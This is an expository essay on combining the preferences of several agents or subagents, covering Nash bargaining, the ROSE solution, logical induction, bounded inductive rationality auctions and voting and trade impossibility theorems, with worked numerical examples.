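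Suppose Alice and Bob can't cut the cake. Call giving it to Alice $A$, giving it to Bob $B$, and tossing a fair coin between the two $T$. Harsanyi's sum with equal weights rates all three the same. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this long before Garrabrant. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), he argued that society should prefer the toss because it gives both of them a fair chance. He was willing to accept the independence axiom for one person's choices but not for society's, since society may care how it reaches a result as well as what the result is.

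The product agrees with Diamond. Under $A$, the partners' expected utilities are 1 and 0, so the product is 0. It is also 0 under $B$. Under $T$, each partner expects 0.5, and the product is 0.25. The group strictly prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which no expected utility maximiser can do. The conflict with independence takes four steps:

1. The group prefers $T$ to $A$, because 0.25 is more than 0.
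2. By the independence axiom, it must then prefer an even chance of $T$ or $B$ to an even chance of $A$ or $B$.
3. An even chance of $T$ or $B$ gives Alice the cake with a probability of 1/4 and Bob with a probability of 3/4. The product is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.
4. An even chance of $A$ or $B$ is just the fair toss again, with a product of 0.25. The group prefers this gamble, so it violates the axiom.

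If the group multiplied the utilities in each outcome before averaging, it would obey the independence axiom but value the coin toss at 0, because one partner always ends up with nothing. Throwing the cake away would also have a value of 0, yet both partners would much prefer the toss. By Harsanyi's theorem, if the group is to respect unanimous preferences among lotteries and also value an even chance, it must give up one of the axioms, and independence is the natural candidate.

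### Tossing again

The main reply to Diamond is that the group will want to toss the coin again after it lands. Suppose Alice wins. Giving her the cake has a product of 0 and a second toss has a product of 0.25, so the group prefers to toss again. The same is true after each later toss. If someone takes 1% of the remaining cake for each new toss, the first one still has a product of about 0.245, so the group accepts. After a hundred such tosses, 37% of the cake is left and the group still hasn't given it to anyone.

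In 1989 the economist Mark Machina answered this kind of argument with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child directly. The daughter wins the toss, and the son points out that his mother still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. She answers that he has had his chance. Machina argues that the case for tossing again assumes that a decision maker should treat the rest of the decision as if it had just begun. An agent that rejects independence has no reason to accept this assumption, because it already believes that what might have happened affects the value of what does happen. The mother wanted only one toss, and she carries out her plan by giving her daughter the treat.

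A defender of expected utility can reach the same result by counting "Alice gets the cake after a fair toss" and "Alice gets the cake without a toss" as different outcomes. The group can then prefer the first without breaking any axiom. But if outcomes may include their whole history, hardly any behaviour will violate the axioms, so the axioms are of little use for predicting what a group will do.

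Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Boston | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| California | 3 | 10 | 30 |

They would choose Boston over Atlanta if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which they would accept. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 and Bob expects 8.2, for a product of 27.9. With Boston as the fallback, they expect 3 and 8.6, for a product of 25.8. They choose Atlanta as the fallback because the chance of California already gives Bob so much.

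Now suppose the offer falls through. If the couple decides afresh, it will pay a small fee to switch to Boston, which it could have had for free by planning on it. Garrabrant replies that the couple doesn't want to switch, because its members are *updateless*. They keep to the plan that was best before they got the news, and still give weight to the possibility in which Bob got the job. He says that couples who never made a plan can work out what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it before the news, and do that.

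The parts of an agent can gain by agreeing on a plan early. In another of Garrabrant's examples, one part of a person wants to save the world and has a weight of 2/3, while another wants to play video games and has a weight of 1/3. She is in one of five equally likely worlds, where her work does 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good. If the parts bargain after she learns which world she is in, she works two-thirds of the time whichever it is. If they bargain beforehand, she works all the time in the three worlds where work does the most good and plays all the time in the other two. Across the five worlds, the total good she does rises from 10 to 12 and her total playing time from 1.67 to 2. Both parts therefore expect to gain from bargaining early, but each has to accept getting nothing in some worlds.

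The exploitation argument therefore proves only that a group that violates independence must keep its agreements or lose out, not that a group must satisfy independence. Thornley defended incomplete preferences in a similar way, by arguing that an agent can escape a money pump if it takes account of options it can no longer reach.

This is a bigger problem for the couple than for Machina's mother. If they don't use coins, Atlanta is the better plan only when the chance of an offer was above 2/9, or about 22%. So where they should live for the rest of their lives depends on how likely an offer was, even though it will now never come. They can at least remember a plan they made at the time, but if they are reconstructing one they never made, Alice has a reason to recall the chance as 30% and Bob as 10%. It is also unclear how far back they should go, since either of them might have been lucky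 in many other ways before they met. Agreements that members really made seem a sound basis for this sort of behaviour, but hypothetical ones leave so much to argue about that subagents with power of their own may not keep to them.

### Moving the zero point

A sum of utilities doesn't depend on where we put each member's zero, because moving a zero adds the same amount to every option. A product does. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the partners' fallbacks, measured in cake. Nash's rule maximises $(a - f_A)(1 - a - f_B)$, which gives Alice a share of

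$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + f_A - f_B)$$

If both fallbacks are 0, she gets half. If she could get 0.2 of a cake elsewhere, she gets 0.6, which seems reasonable. But suppose she has no alternative and instead threatens to wreck some of Bob's equipment, worth 0.4 of a cake to him, if the talks fail. Then $f_B = -0.4$, and she gets 0.7 without having to carry out the threat.

Alex Appel's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* finds the same flaw in the CoCo value, a related rule for players who can pay each other. If one player has an option that they don't care about but that the other would pay \$1,000 to avoid, the first player should receive \$500 under this rule. Players who expect to bargain this way therefore have an incentive to invent worse ways to hurt each other. Garrabrant suggests setting the zero at some default state of affairs, perhaps one that respects boundaries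 between people, but he doesn't say how to find it.

The product also needs a rule for weights when the number of members changes. Suppose one of Alice's drives becomes a separate member with the same utility function as hers. If all three members count equally, the group maximises $a^2(1-a)$ and gives Alice's side two-thirds of the cake. We can prevent this by dividing Alice's old weight between her and the new member. But we then need to know which members came from a split, and in a mind we may be unable to tell.

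Another difficulty is that the answer depends on which options we include. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten tokens, each worth \$1 to her and \$3 to him. Nash's rule gives each of them five, worth \$5 to Alice and \$15 to Bob. But if Bob takes all ten and pays Alice \$10, she has \$10 and he has \$20, so both are better off. As *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues in a similar case, the mistake is to treat the possible splits of the tokens as the bargainers' only options.

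### The ROSE solution

Only the CoCo value satisfies all the conditions on its list, so Appel tried to solve the threat problem by dropping one of them, the condition that having more options never leaves a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If Alice's car has never had a steering wheel, through no fault of hers, a sensible opponent will swerve. If someone gives her a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that she take turns swerving. Similarly, Bob might pay a lot to someone whose nature left them no choice but to harm him, but that is no reason to pay someone who has other options.

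His first idea was to set the fallbacks by having each player do what is best for themselves, given what the other does, rather than what hurts the other most. There are usually many such fallbacks, and he found no principled way to choose one. A commenter objected that a player who can adopt any policy can adopt one of carrying out a threat if talks fail, so the players may actually end up at the harsh fallback.

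His later proposal, ROSE, stands for *random-order surplus extraction*. The simplest case has one player who acts and another who can only pay. Suppose Bob can use a vat in one of three ways, with these values in dollars:

| Bob's action | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brew lager for himself | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Brew stout for Alice's customers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Pour the dregs over her doorstep | −6 | 3 | −3 |

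Everyone should want Bob to brew stout, but the CoCo value and ROSE differ on how much Alice pays him. Under the CoCo value, Bob ends up with half of the \$10 total plus half of the largest lead over Alice that he could get in a fight. He could get a \$9 lead by pouring the dregs, so he ends up with \$9.50 and Alice with \$0.50. Without the dregs, his largest lead would be \$4 and he would end up with \$7. Under ROSE, Alice only has to make brewing stout as good for Bob as brewing lager, which is the best he could do for himself. He ends up with \$4 and she ends up with \$6, whether or not he could pour the dregs.

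When both players can act, ROSE imagines that a coin decides who moves first. The first player commits to an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that maximises their total. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the most that each player could keep by moving first, and let $M$ be the largest total that the two can produce together. The player who moves second offers to secure $M$, guarantees the first player's $S$, and keeps the rest. Averaging over the two orders, the first player on our list gets

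$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(M + S_1 - S_2)$$

and the other gets the remainder. In the example, $M = 10$, Alice's $S$ is 10 − 4 = 6 and Bob's is 4, which gives her 5 + 1 = 6 as before.

ROSE also differs from Nash's rule in how it treats threats. If Alice could get 0.2 of a cake elsewhere, Bob can't credibly ask for more than 0.8, and both rules give her 0.6. If she instead threatens to wreck his equipment, ROSE still gives her 0.5. Under ROSE, a fallback matters only because it limits what the other side can demand, and her threat doesn't limit Bob's demand.

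Appel proved that ROSE always reaches the largest total when players can pay each other, that each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone, and that adding actions that only destroy someone's utility changes nothing. He also proved that ROSE is the only solution that satisfies a short list of conditions when one player can only pay, but he had no equally convincing proof for the general case. Bargains without payments can have several ROSE solutions, so the players may have to bargain again over which to use.

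The protection against threats is also incomplete. It covers harm that Alice could do regardless of what Bob does, but not harm that depends on his choice. If she can make every response except the one she wants go badly, she gains, but only in proportion to what she gets out of it, not to how much she could hurt him. If both players become very good at this, the result approaches an even mixture of Alice getting everything she wants and Bob getting everything he wants.

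The less powerful side of a bargain also loses out. Bob gets none of the gain from brewing stout, because Alice pays him only what he could have had anyway. One commenter imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf that only one customer wants. He would otherwise throw it away, so under ROSE the customer pays a cent. If the ingredients cost a dollar, he can recover that only by getting her to commit to a price before he bakes.

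Ngo finds it suggestive that Appel and Garrabrant both abandoned "independence", but the similarity may be looser than that. Garrabrant rejects a rule about gambles, whereas Appel set out to break the rule that extra actions never hurt the player who has them. So a brewery could use ROSE to decide what each partner is paid and still choose what to brew by adding up dollars.

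## Markets and auctions inside an agent

When a group forecasts by averaging its members' estimates, each member has a reason to exaggerate. If Alice thinks the probability of rain is 0.8 and says so, and Bob says 0.3, the average is 0.55. If Alice says 1 instead, the average rises to 0.65, which is closer to what she believes. If Bob responds by saying 0, the average becomes 0.5 and no longer reflects what either of them knows.

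A market makes exaggeration costly. Suppose the partners trade a share that pays \$1 if it rains, and the brewery uses the share's price as its probability of rain. Alice thinks the share is worth 80 cents, so she would have to overpay to push the price any higher. If the partners start with equal money and bet by Kelly's rule, the price settles at their average forecast, and whoever predicts better then gains influence over it, as under Critch's formula. Ngo proposes that subagents combine their predictions in this way. Each subagent can specialise in what it knows, and any that notices two contradictory prices can profit by trading until they are consistent.

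### Beliefs as prices

The most developed theory of this kind began with a different problem, uncertainty about mathematics. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. The reasoner would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a computer program can meet.

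Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow *deductive process*, such as a program that lists theorems, adds to a stock of proven statements. A *trader* is a program that uses the prices so far to calculate how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. It must be *efficiently computable*, meaning that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

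To judge a trader, we value its cash and shares in every *world* that the proofs so far have not ruled out, where a world labels each statement true or false. If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$ and $D_n$ is the set of statements proven by day $n$, the possible values are

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\}$$

The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, so it risks a limited sum for unlimited gains. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

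Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never risked more than \$5, and its profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of one statement at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for \$5 in all. If someone then proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least \$10, even if nobody can ever prove which one.

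Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the first $n$ traders from a list that contains every efficiently computable trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of \$1, \$2, \$3 and so on, and shrinks any order that could take a copy over its budget in some world not yet ruled out.
3. It adds the copies together into one large trader, giving the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$.
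4. It searches for prices at which the large trader's orders that day gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to \$1, so the large trader never gains more than that. If any trader on the list exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The large trader would then make unlimited gains, since the weights keep the other copies' combined losses small. So no trader on the list exploits the market.

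Step 4 needs a proof that such prices exist. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of each statement the large trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. If the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each statement, the trader either makes no trade, buys at \$1 or sells at \$0, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation to these prices by brute-force search.

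Continuity matters because some statements are about the market itself, such as "this statement's price is below 50 cents". A trader that buys this statement at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price will never stop trading, whatever the price. A continuous trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling, so there is a price near 50 cents at which it does neither.

### What the criterion guarantees

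Prices in a logical inductor converge. If the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high, without ever holding more than one share. The prices are also coherent in the limit, meaning they obey the laws of probability. For example, if two statements can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" must approach the sum of their prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit forever by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one.

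More usefully, prices can become accurate before the deductive process finds a proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but runs so slowly that the deductive process needs years to check each case. If a simple pattern generates the statements "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", then once the market has learned the pattern, it prices each statement close to 1 by day $n$. If no efficient pattern predicts which statements in a sequence are true, their prices approach the frequency of true statements. For example, the statement that a remote digit of π is a 7 gets a price of about 10 cents, assuming that such digits are hard to predict.

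The prices are calibrated in the sense that, among statements priced at about 80 cents, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it converges, but it may not converge. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each block is entirely true or entirely false, depending on an unpredictable digit. A good reasoner should price every statement at 50 cents. If the last block turns out true, at least 90% of the 1,111 statements are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated even though its prices were reasonable.

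In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, that it is computable and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and the other ten followed. This is good evidence that a market is a natural way to describe belief.

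It is much weaker evidence about how any real mind works, because the theory provides no useful information about speed. No program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to come within a given distance of 1. The price of an unprovable statement stays below 1 in the limit, so we could use such a program to find out whether any statement is provable, which no program can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

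### Why prices don't choose actions

They also point out that it doesn't make decisions. One could try to add decisions by having a market predict the agent's actions, which the agent then takes. Ngo objects that someone who expects a plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, whereas someone who wants it to happen has to secure every part.

For example, suppose the brewery can launch either a stout or a lager on Saturday, and each launch requires the right malt, labels and stall. If three separate markets settle these steps, each with an independent 60% chance of choosing stout, the chance that all three agree is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. Otherwise, the brewery may end up with stout malt and lager labels, so someone needs to control all three steps at once.

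Another difficulty is that an agent's forecasts affect which of its forecasts it can check. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would yield and takes whichever it has proved better. One statement it might prove is "If the agent takes the five, it gets \$5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing." If it finds a proof, it will take the five. The statement will then be true, because in logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true. So the agent can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove the statement itself. If its search finds this proof first, it takes the five.

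Prices have a similar problem. We calculate the chance that taking the ten pays \$10 by dividing the price of "the agent takes the ten and gets \$10" by the price of "the agent takes the ten". If everyone expects the agent to take the five, both prices are close to zero, so their ratio could be almost anything. A trader who is wrong about the ten loses almost nothing, because the agent never takes it. An agent could solve this by occasionally choosing at random, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) did not want rationality to depend on randomising, so *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* does not rely on what an untaken option would have paid.

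### Bidding for control

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round $t$, it picks one of several options, announces an estimate $\alpha_t$ of its reward, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$ in each round. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where $h_t$ is higher than $\alpha_t$.

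A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. First, it must not overestimate on average in the long run, so the limit of

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha_t - r_t)$$

must not be above zero. Second, it must have a good reason to keep rejecting any hypothesis. For each hypothesis there must be a set $M$ of test rounds, in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. Either the agent rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or the hypothesis's record on those tests,

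$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t),$$

falls without limit.

Neither condition achieves much alone. An agent could satisfy the first by always making a bad choice and expecting a bad result. But suppose an agent meets both conditions, and one hypothesis always predicts a reward of 0.6 and following it always yields 0.6. The hypothesis's record never falls, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some point on must estimate at least 0.6. By the first condition, the agent's average reward must then be at least 0.6.

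To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder picks the option, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

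Suppose three rules compete to run the brewery's stall. The reward is the share of the day's stock that sells. The stout rule always recommends stout and promises 0.9. The lager rule always recommends lager and promises 0.6. The weather rule recommends lager on dry days, promising 0.6, and stout on wet days, promising 0.8. Their starting wealth is 0.80, 0.70 and 0.52, and each gets an allowance of 0.05 per round. The table lists bids and wealth in the order stout, lager, weather.

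| Round | Bids | Winner | Reward | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dry) | 0.80, 0.60, 0.52 | Stout rule | 0.4 | 0.45, 0.75, 0.57 |
| 2 (dry) | 0.45, 0.60, 0.57 | Lager rule | 0.6 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.62 |
| 3 (wet) | 0.50, 0.60, 0.62 | Weather rule | 0.8 | 0.55, 0.85, 0.85 |

The stout rule promises too much and loses control after one bad day. The lager rule earns the reward it promised and breaks even. The weather rule is the best of the three, but it can't win until it has accumulated enough allowances. After one success, it can afford to bid its full promise of 0.8 on the next wet day.

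The estimates in these rounds add up to 2.02 and the rewards to 1.8. The hypotheses paid the excess of 0.22 from their wealth. Since wealth never falls below zero, total overestimation can never exceed the money handed out. Oesterheld and colleagues let the allowances shrink towards zero while each hypothesis's total allowance still grows without limit, so the average overestimation also approaches zero.

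In their example, hypothesis number $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. After 1,000 rounds, the average overestimation is at most about 0.012, but the tenth hypothesis would need more than 10²¹ rounds to save up 0.5 from allowances alone. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$, it would need only about 660 rounds, but the bound on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds rises to about 0.10. The agent must therefore trade off accurate estimates against giving new hypotheses a chance.

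### What the auction achieves

The main theorems are about the long run:

- If the hypotheses can be computed within some time limit, an agent that covers them all can be computed in only slightly more time. If it covers *every* hypothesis within the limit, it generally can't stay within the limit itself.
- If some option is guaranteed to pay at least a certain amount, and the agent can efficiently identify the option and the amount, its average reward will be at least the average guarantee.
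- The same holds for options whose payoffs look random to anything with the agent's computing power, with their average payoff in place of the guarantee.

Suppose the agent can either take a sure payment or bet that a distant binary digit of π is a 1. If it can't predict such digits, it learns to bet when the sure payment is below 1/2 and to take the payment when it is above 1/2.

The second theorem solves the five-and-ten problem, at least for an agent that faces it repeatedly. Some hypothesis recommends taking the \$10 and promises a reward of 1, counting \$10 as 1, and the agent gets that reward whenever it takes the \$10. The agent therefore can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, whatever it has proved about taking the \$10. The theorem also covers a case in which one option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An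 agent that always knew what both options were worth would contradict itself, because it would want whichever one it wasn't going to choose. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 1/2 almost every time.

The usual standard for learning from competing advisers is *regret*, the gap between what an agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues give a case where minimising regret makes an agent earn less. Suppose an agent chooses option 1 with probability $p$. Option 1 pays $1/4 + p/2$, and option 2 pays $p/4$ more than option 1. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25.

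The theory also meets Kulveit's demand that wholes and parts be the same type of object. A hypothesis and an agent both consist of a choice and an estimate, so one agent can serve as a hypothesis inside another, though by the first theorem the outer agent generally needs more computing power than the agents it covers. A logical inductor, by contrast, outputs prices rather than trades, so it can't join a larger market without an extra rule for trading.

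### Paying for a chain of steps

In these auctions, each round's winner collects only that round's reward, so a hypothesis earns nothing for using Monday to prepare for Saturday's launch. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that bidding on combinations of decisions could help. Earlier researchers tried having each step pay the one before it.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland designed the *bucket brigade* for systems of many if-then rules. Each rule has a strength and bids a fraction of it for the right to act. A winning rule pays its bid to the rule whose action triggered it, and only the last rule in a chain receives the outside reward. Suppose three rules start with zero strength, each bids a tenth of its strength, and every completed chain earns 10. After one run, the last rule has 10. In the second run it pays 1 to the middle rule, and in the third the middle rule pays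 0.1 to the first. If the chain keeps running, all three strengths approach 100. But credit travels back slowly, and experimenters found long chains hard to build and maintain.

Eric Baum blamed such failures on poorly enforced property rights. In his *Hayek machine*, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, one small program at a time owns the whole world. It buys the world from the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward, and then sells the world to the highest bidder. Programs can pass money to one another but can't create it, so a program can get rich only by earning rewards or by leaving the world in a state that others will pay for. Rich programs produce mutated offspring, and bankrupt ones disappear.

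Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that an economy that started from random code learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods solved stacks of at most 8 blocks. Another economy learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. These results are impressive for programs with no common plan, but the puzzles had clear rules and an outside judge.

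Michael Chang and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 with learning agents that bid in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid. In a single auction, no bidder can do better than bidding what the prize is worth to it. But the seller, the agent whose work made the next step possible, also receives only the runner-up's bid. If the best next step is worth 0.8 and the second best 0.5, the seller gets 0.5 and will undervalue its own work. Chang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a clone, so that the runner-up also bids 0.8. They proved that the best solution for the whole society is then an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its bids alone, but they did not prove that learning always reaches it.

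### Whether bidders stay honest

Ngo thinks an auction like the one Oesterheld and colleagues designed would discourage subagents from overselling their plans, because a rational subagent never bids more than the reward it expects. But a calculating bidder would bid less than that. In round 3, the weather rule only needs to beat the lager rule's bid of 0.60, so if it has enough money, it should bid 0.61 and keep the difference. The agent would still serve stout but would underestimate its reward. A second-price auction removes the incentive to underbid.

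Overbidding can't bankrupt a rival, because only the winner pays, but it can shut a rival out for a while. Suppose the stout rule has saved up 10 and bids 0.65 on every dry day, against the lager rule's 0.60. Leaving allowances aside, the stout rule loses 0.25 a round and keeps control for 38 rounds, each of which costs the brewery 0.2. The long-run theorems allow this because the rule must first have earned its savings by delivering more than it bid, and the savings eventually run out, though a firm could fail before then.

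A bidder that cares only about wealth would have no reason to bid more than it expects to earn, but Ngo's subagents have goals of their own. A subagent that would give up 0.3 in wealth to see stout served should bid up to 0.7 for a day on which stout earns 0.4. It could cover the difference with money it earned elsewhere through good forecasts. Ngo's claim therefore holds only if the reward includes everything the bidders want.

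Collusion is another risk. If two subagents both know that stout will earn 0.8 on a wet day, competing in a second-price auction leaves them with no profit. If one stays out, the other pays only the lager rule's 0.60, and they can share the 0.2 saved. In a chain of sales, the lower price takes money from whoever did the preparation, and colluding clones would defeat the purpose of cloning. Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem limits such cartels because it covers every efficient hypothesis, including an outsider that recommends stout and promises 0.79, but a mind with five or six subagents may have no such outsider.

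The most serious weakness is that the criterion requires tests but doesn't say when they must happen. Oesterheld and colleagues use this freedom to prove a theorem about two of their agents playing a game against each other, which implies that the two can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. In the proof, the agents cooperate in, say, 90% of rounds, and both estimate that they will get 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 would earn 1 if it were tested in a cooperative round, but its tests take place only in the remaining rounds, when the other player is also defecting. Each test therefore earns 0.3 and lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.6, so the agent can go on rejecting it.

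Here the selective testing leads to cooperation, which both players prefer to mutual defection. But the same theorem allows almost any pattern of play in which each player gets more than it could guarantee alone, including outcomes barely better than mutual defection. Subagents that control when a rival is tested could use the same method to discredit a good idea.

Ngo's version of the five-and-ten problem has a similar gap. He imagines one subagent that calculates what the agent gets if it takes the five and another that does the same for the ten, and suggests that the agent solves the problem only if the two reason about each other in the right way. Suppose they bid for control. If the second subagent reasons that it is bound to lose, it can prove anything about what would happen if it won, including that the ten is worthless. It then bids nothing, and the agent takes the five forever without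 ever testing that conclusion. With only these two subagents, the agent even meets both of Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions, since it estimates \$5, gets \$5 and never rejects a higher promise. To be sure of finding the ten, the agent needs a third subagent willing to bid on it.

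## Voting over values, and the coalitional agency hypothesis

A market can pool the owners' forecasts but not their values, because rainfall settles a bet on rain but no later event can settle a bet on whether the brewery *should* prefer stout. An auction doesn't help either, because it pays each winning plan its reward, and the owners must first agree on what counts as a reward. If they average their ratings of each beer, both have a reason to exaggerate, and neither loses money by doing so. Ngo therefore thinks that a coalition should vote on its values.

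### Honest ballots

Suppose the brewery's seven employees vote on what to brew, the beer with the most votes wins, and a tie keeps the current beer, stout. Three want stout and three want lager. The seventh likes porter best, then lager, then stout. If she votes for porter, the tie leaves her with stout, her last choice. If she pretends to like lager best, lager wins.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is almost universal. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* covers any rule that picks a single winner from the members' rankings without using chance. Every such rule has at least one of these features:

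- It sometimes rewards a member for misreporting her ranking.
- It never lets more than two options win.
- It has a dictator, who always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

In a majority vote between two beers, nobody gains by lying, because voting for the one you like less can only help it win. With three beers, a group has to let one person decide, accept that people can sometimes gain by lying, or leave the choice partly to chance.

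Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied voting rules that can use chance to pick the winner. If such a rule gives members no reason to misreport their preferences, a member who swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot can change only those two options' chances of winning, and she cannot make the one she moved up less likely to win. The employees' vote fails this test, because stout went from a certain win to a certain loss when the seventh employee moved lager above porter.

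Members have no reason to misreport their preferences if the rule draws one ballot from a hat and chooses its favourite, or draws two beers from a hat and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every rule with this property is a lottery over rules that either depend on only one member's ballot or restrict the result to a fixed pair of options. A rule restricted to a pair can choose a beer even when everyone prefers a third. If there are at least three options, and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below another, then only lotteries over dictators are left. The lottery that draws each member's ballot with equal probability is called the *random ballot*.

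Even a random ballot can leave both partners worse off than a compromise would. Suppose Alice values stout at 1 and lager at 0, Bob values lager at 1 and stout at 0, and both value brown ale at 0.7. A random ballot gives each of them an expected 0.5. Both would do better with brown ale, but it never wins because it is neither partner's favourite. Changing the odds doesn't solve the problem. If Alice's ballot has a 60% chance of being drawn, she expects 0.6 and Bob expects 0.4, so both would prefer a compromise worth 0.7 to her and 0.5 to him. Gibbard uses compromises like this to prove that a voting rule under which no member can gain by lying can avoid all such losses only by making one member a dictator.

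Aanund Hylland showed, in an unpublished paper, that random dictatorship is still the only kind of rule left when ballots report the strength of preferences, such as the 0.7, as well as their order. Ties cause further trouble, and subagents will often be indifferent. For example, a person's drive to sleep presumably has no preference about beer. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of extending random dictatorship to ballots with ties is both efficient and honest, even under a much weaker standard of honesty.

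### Paying for agreement

A group that can use money has more options, because it can pay members to give way. The basic limit on such payments comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. Suppose Bob owns a pump that Alice might buy. Each knows what the pump is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a range, where the ranges overlap. The theorem says that no procedure can do all of the following:

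- make honesty each side's best policy when the other is honest;
- leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part;
- transfer the pump whenever it is worth more to Alice;
- run without money from outside.

The result also covers haggling, in which nobody reports a value. For any way of haggling, we could build a machine that asks both sides for their values and then haggles for each as they would have. If one side could do better by lying to the machine, it could also have done better by haggling differently.

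Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from \$0 to \$100. An outsider would have to contribute \$16.67 on average to make every worthwhile sale happen, which is as much as Alice and Bob together gain from the sales on average. Without the outsider, the best possible procedure sells the pump only if it is worth at least \$25 more to Alice than to Bob. In one such procedure, both name a price, and the pump sells at the midpoint if hers is higher. In equilibrium, Bob asks for two-thirds of his value plus \$25, and Alice offers two-thirds of hers plus \$8.33. If the pump is worth \$40 to him and \$60 to her, he asks for \$51.67 and she offers \$48.33, so there is no sale and they miss out on a gain of \$20.

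About 44% of worthwhile sales fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the pair still gets 84% of the possible gains. A fixed price of \$50, which either side may refuse, would get them 75%, and neither would have a reason to lie. For a single item, a fixed price allows every sale that both sides would accept at that price, but *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility returns when they trade several units or several kinds of goods.

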